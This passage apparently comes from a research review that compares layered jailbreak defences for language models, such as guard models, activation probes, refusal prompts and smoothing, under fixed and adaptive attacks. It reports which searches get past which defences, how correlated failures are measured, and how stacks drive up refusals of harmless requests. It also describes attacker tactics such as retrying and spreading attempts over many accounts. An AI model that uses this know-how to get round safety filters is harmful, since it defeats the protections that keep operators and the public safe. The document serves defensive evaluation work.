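A mathematical proof can limit the risk from every attack, including ones not yet invented, but only while its assumptions hold. Consensus sampling assumes that enough of the models in the group are safe, and an attacker can try to break that assumption. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that attack strings stop working when some of their characters are changed. Researchers checked this mainly on strings made for undefended models, so in practice the guarantee is little stronger than a test on known attacks.

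A defence can do very well on one kind of test and fail another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a filter that blocks prompts containing improbable text. It blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a known optimised string, but none of the 100 prompts from a search that used only fluent sentences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

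### Refusing more, or telling harm apart

A defence can make a model refuse more requests of every kind, or make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, call the first effect safety shift and the second harmfulness discrimination. To separate the two effects, they asked a model whether it would comply with each request and recorded the probability of a refusal.

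Suppose a model refuses harmful requests with an average probability of 0.4 and harmless ones with 0.1. A defence that raises these to 0.7 and 0.4 only shifts both probabilities, since the gap is still 0.3. One that changes them to 0.6 and 0.05 widens the gap to 0.55, so the model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

Safety reminders in the system prompt and additional safety training mostly made models more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not. Rewriting the request, for example by adding an analysis of the user's intention, mostly helped models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Random changes to the text or image had little of either effect. Long and colleagues attribute this to the fact that their tests didn't include attack strings that break when slightly altered.

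They then combined defences on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads text and images. MM-SafetyBench and MOSSBench are public test sets, and MOSSBench includes harmless requests that look alarming. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful blocked | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful blocked | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
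|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Example refusals in the prompt | 15% | 97% | 37% | 95% |
| Safety training | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Example refusals and safety training | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| Safety reminder | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Intention analysis | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Safety reminder and intention analysis | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |

Example refusals and safety training both work by shifting the model towards refusal. Together they blocked the largest share of harmful requests, but they also refused more harmless ones. On MM-SafetyBench, the pair blocked 60%, whereas two independent filters with the same individual rates would have blocked 32%. On MOSSBench, the pair blocked 65%, slightly below the 69% expected from independent filters. Because both defences act on the same model, their separate results don't reliably predict their combined effect.

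Long and colleagues conclude that combining a shift with better discrimination gives a more balanced result. The results on MM-SafetyBench support this. The reminder and the intention analysis together blocked six times as many harmful requests as the undefended model and answered almost as many harmless ones. On MOSSBench, however, the pair answered fewer harmless requests than either defence alone and was no better than safety training by itself. Combining two ways of rewriting the request hardly improved safety.

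These results all come from fixed test sets, with no attacker who knew about the defences. Even so, most combinations failed to block a large share of the harmful requests. One of the exceptions, which removed the image from the model's input, blocked 96% of harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench but answered only 25% of the harmless ones.

### Combinations tested against known attacks

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defences and many combinations of them under the same rules. They started with 19 attacks, each a single message sent to a model whose internals the attacker can't see, and kept five that worked well on undefended models. An attacker could send 5 to 80 queries per request, depending on the type of attack, and succeeded if any one of them worked.

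Combinations of guards (models that classify text as safe or harmful) did well, although no defence was best on every measure. Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different needs. In each, any one guard can block the exchange. Luo and Han measured attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and answer quality on three newer models.

| Combination | Average reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
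|---|---|---|---|
| Two small input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |

The largest combination also worked on two models from 2026 and on 200 mostly new requests. It stopped every attack on GPT-5.4-mini and reduced attack success on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by more than 96% on average. It refused about 8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, while neither model refused any without it.

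The average for Gemini combines one attack that still succeeded on 16.5% of requests with four that never succeeded. An attacker who knew this would use only the one that worked. Repeated tries also help an attacker against stacked defences. On Vicuna with two output guards, one attack succeeded on 14% of requests in a single round of three prompts and on 56% after twelve rounds.

An extra layer doesn't always help. When the safety reminder was added to two input guards and three output guards, one attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 19% to 5%, but another's rose from 1% to 5%. On GPT-3.5, the second attack's success rate rose from 1% to 7%. These increases are only 4 and 6 requests out of 100, but Luo and Han accept that layers may interact, and that choosing the best defences at each stage separately may miss the best combination.

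They chose the attacks using undefended models, so their results support only the claim about known attacks. One of the five attacks is called Adaptive, but here it was a fixed prompt from an earlier paper, and one of the input guards blocked it every time.

Xu and colleagues' survey tested five defences separately against 13 attacks on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Hidden State Guard, which reads the model's activations, stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the attacks on both models. It was much weaker against the multi-message attack described earlier and against translated requests, where it stopped 20% on Mistral and 49% on Llama.

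Other defences did better where Hidden State Guard was weak. A safety reminder stopped 78% and 95% of the translated requests on the two models, and Llama Guard stopped 87% and 72%. The survey tested no combinations, so it doesn't show whether stacking these defences would stop nearly all attacks, as an operator might expect from these results. Its 13 attacks are also general methods, not searches designed to get past a particular defence.

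### Seven layers under adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven defences and tested it with attacks that took the defences into account. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, which is easy to jailbreak, and they repeated the tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is harder. They used the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench and ran every search three times from different random starts.

The stack contains a filter for improbable text, a simpler check for unusual tokens, and a guard model with 8 billion parameters. Two linear probes read the target's activations, one from a middle layer and one from an early one. A system prompt encourages refusal, and the last defence is a form of smoothing that uses four altered copies. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filter, the token check and both probes to block about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

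The table shows results on Vicuna with each defence used alone. The genetic search evolves fluent prompts over many generations. In the rewriting search, a language model revises its prompt based on the target's reply. Both searches were tuned to the defence they faced, but the fixed string was not.

| Defence | Success: fixed string | Success: genetic search | Success: rewriting search | Harmless requests refused |
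|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 0% | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Unusual-token check | 32% | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Middle-layer probe | 29% | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 32% | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal prompt | 13% | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Smoothing | 5% | 65% | 19% | 20% |

Five of the seven defences made no measurable difference to the genetic search. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts from this search. Hidden State Guard also relies on activations, so the probe's failure is a reason for caution about its near-perfect results.

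The best defence to keep depends on which search the attacker uses. The guard was by far the best against the genetic search, where the refusal prompt was useless, but the refusal prompt was the best against the rewriting search. The guard made little difference to the rewriting search, which failed in 81% of attempts against it and 78% against the undefended model, although Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81% in the guard's defence.

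The rewriting search tried only 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search, so its lower success rates elsewhere in the table may only reflect its smaller budget. But the smaller budget can't explain why it did better against the guard. An operator who had tested only one kind of attack would have misjudged the guard's strength.

### Three ways to measure shared failure

If two defences let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, the share that gets through both is

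p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 20%, both fail on 4% of prompts when ρ is 0, on 12% when it is 0.5 and on 20% when it is 1. A second defence therefore still helps when failures are correlated, as long as it blocks something that the first one misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that researchers often estimate this correlation from the wrong data. They distinguish three quantities:

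- **Failure on the same requests.** The attacker makes a separate prompt against each defence, and the tester counts the requests for which both attacks succeed.
- **Failure on the same prompts.** Both defences receive identical text, as they would in a working system, and the formula applies.
- **What gets through the assembled stack.** The attacker searches for prompts that get past all the defences running together.

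Suppose an attacker can beat each of two filters on all 100 requests, but each filter blocks every prompt that beats the other. The filters then fail on the same requests but never on the same prompt. Conversely, a search for prompts that beat the first filter might succeed only on requests 1 to 50, and a search against the second only on requests 51 to 100, even though every prompt found would have beaten both. The filters then share every failure when counted by prompt, but none when counted by the requests on which each search succeeded.

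Neither count sets a limit on how many prompts get through the whole stack. The stack may be stronger than the separate results suggest, because there may be no single prompt that gets past every defence. But an attacker who searches against the whole stack may also find prompts that the separate searches missed, and one defence can change the text that the next one receives.

On Vicuna, the correlations for pairs that didn't include the guard were between 0.49 and 0.65. Most of this correlation came from differences in how hard the requests were, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict, so it isn't strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Two runs of the same search against the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the variation between runs. Adjusting for the undefended model's success on each request reduced the average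 correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every defence on the same 800 prompts, taken from all the genetic searches. The failures of the improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither defence blocked any of the prompts. Running the undefended model on the same prompts shows this, because it fails on exactly the same ones.

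A high block rate can also make a defence look stronger than it is. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost none of those would have worked without it.

On Vicuna, the genetic search got past all seven defences combined on 2.3% of requests and past the guard alone on 3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the guard, the other six defences combined let through 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone and 74% with no defence. Four pairs of defences did no better than the stronger defence in each pair did alone.

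All six separate attacks had succeeded on only 47% of requests, so multiplying or overlapping the separate results would have made the stack look safer than it was. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between the defences, but chance in the attack search may explain much of them. If two runs against the undefended model each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67%. That gap of seven percentage points, without any defence, is close to the gaps of seven to nine points for the four pairs.

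The interactions between defences are much clearer for harmless requests, where there was no search. Tested one at a time, the defences refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no defence had refused alone. It also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Against the genetic search, adding six defences to the guard would add almost no safety and would raise refusals of the 100 harmless requests from 26% to 83%.

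On Llama 2, none of 300 attempts broke the complete stack, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts, which makes it close to the trivial defence of never answering. The undefended model already refused half of the first set and 88% of the second, so Llama 2 was a poor model for testing how much the stack increases refusals of harmless prompts.

CASCADE reports much lower refusal rates, so stac
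king defences doesn't have to block this many harmless requests. Luo and Han discarded defences that reduced answer quality too much before combining the rest, and their newer target models refused none of the harmless test requests when undefended. But their stacks have not been tested against the kind of search that Alotaibi and Ahmed used, so the two studies don't show that a stack can refuse few harmless requests and still be hard for an adaptive attacker to beat.

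Alotaibi and Ahmed studied single-message attacks on two small models from 2023 and used an automated grader to identify the successful ones. When one of them labelled 584 of the answers by hand, attack success rates rose by up to six percentage points, but the conclusion about pairs of defences stayed the same. They recommend that developers always name the attack used and test the complete system, because a defence's strength also depends on the attacker and the model.

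### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders reply that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. If it makes an attack slower or more expensive, some attackers will give up, and others will run out of time or money.

The survey's figures give a rough estimate of how many tokens an attacker needs per success against Llama 3 8B. Without a defence, the attack that needed the fewest tokens used about 890 per request and succeeded on 57.5% of requests, or about 1,500 tokens per success. Hidden State Guard stopped this attack completely. An attacker could switch to another that used about 1,830 tokens per request and would still succeed on about 24% of requests, or about 7,600 tokens per success. If the defence doesn't change how many tokens this second attack uses, it raises the tokens needed per success about fivefold, but 7,600 is still a very small number.

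If the two defences failed independently, adding the safety reminder would raise the attacker's token use to roughly 140,000 per success, about 90 times the original figure. This is the best case for stacking, and it assumes that the attacker keeps using the same 13 attacks. The results on Vicuna show how quickly a defence can stop being useful when the attacker tunes a search to it.

The AISI and FAR.AI tests of whole systems provide better evidence. In both, some models withstood far more time or spending from attackers than others did. But the models also differed in training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of stacking.

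Only one person may need to do the work of finding a universal jailbreak. Anyone who learns the method can then reuse it until the operator notices and blocks it. A defence that takes experts hours to beat may therefore protect against most users at first, but against far fewer once somebody publishes the method.

Extra attempts also give the operator more chances to notice an attack. Luo and Han limited the number of queries partly because repeated suspicious prompts can expose an attacker, and they note that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. If each failed attempt had a 1% chance of getting an account suspended, an attacker who needed ten tries would be caught about 10% of the time, and one who needed 300 about 95% of the time. Suspending accounts doesn't work against someone who runs an open model privately, and an attacker with many accounts can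 spread the attempts among them.
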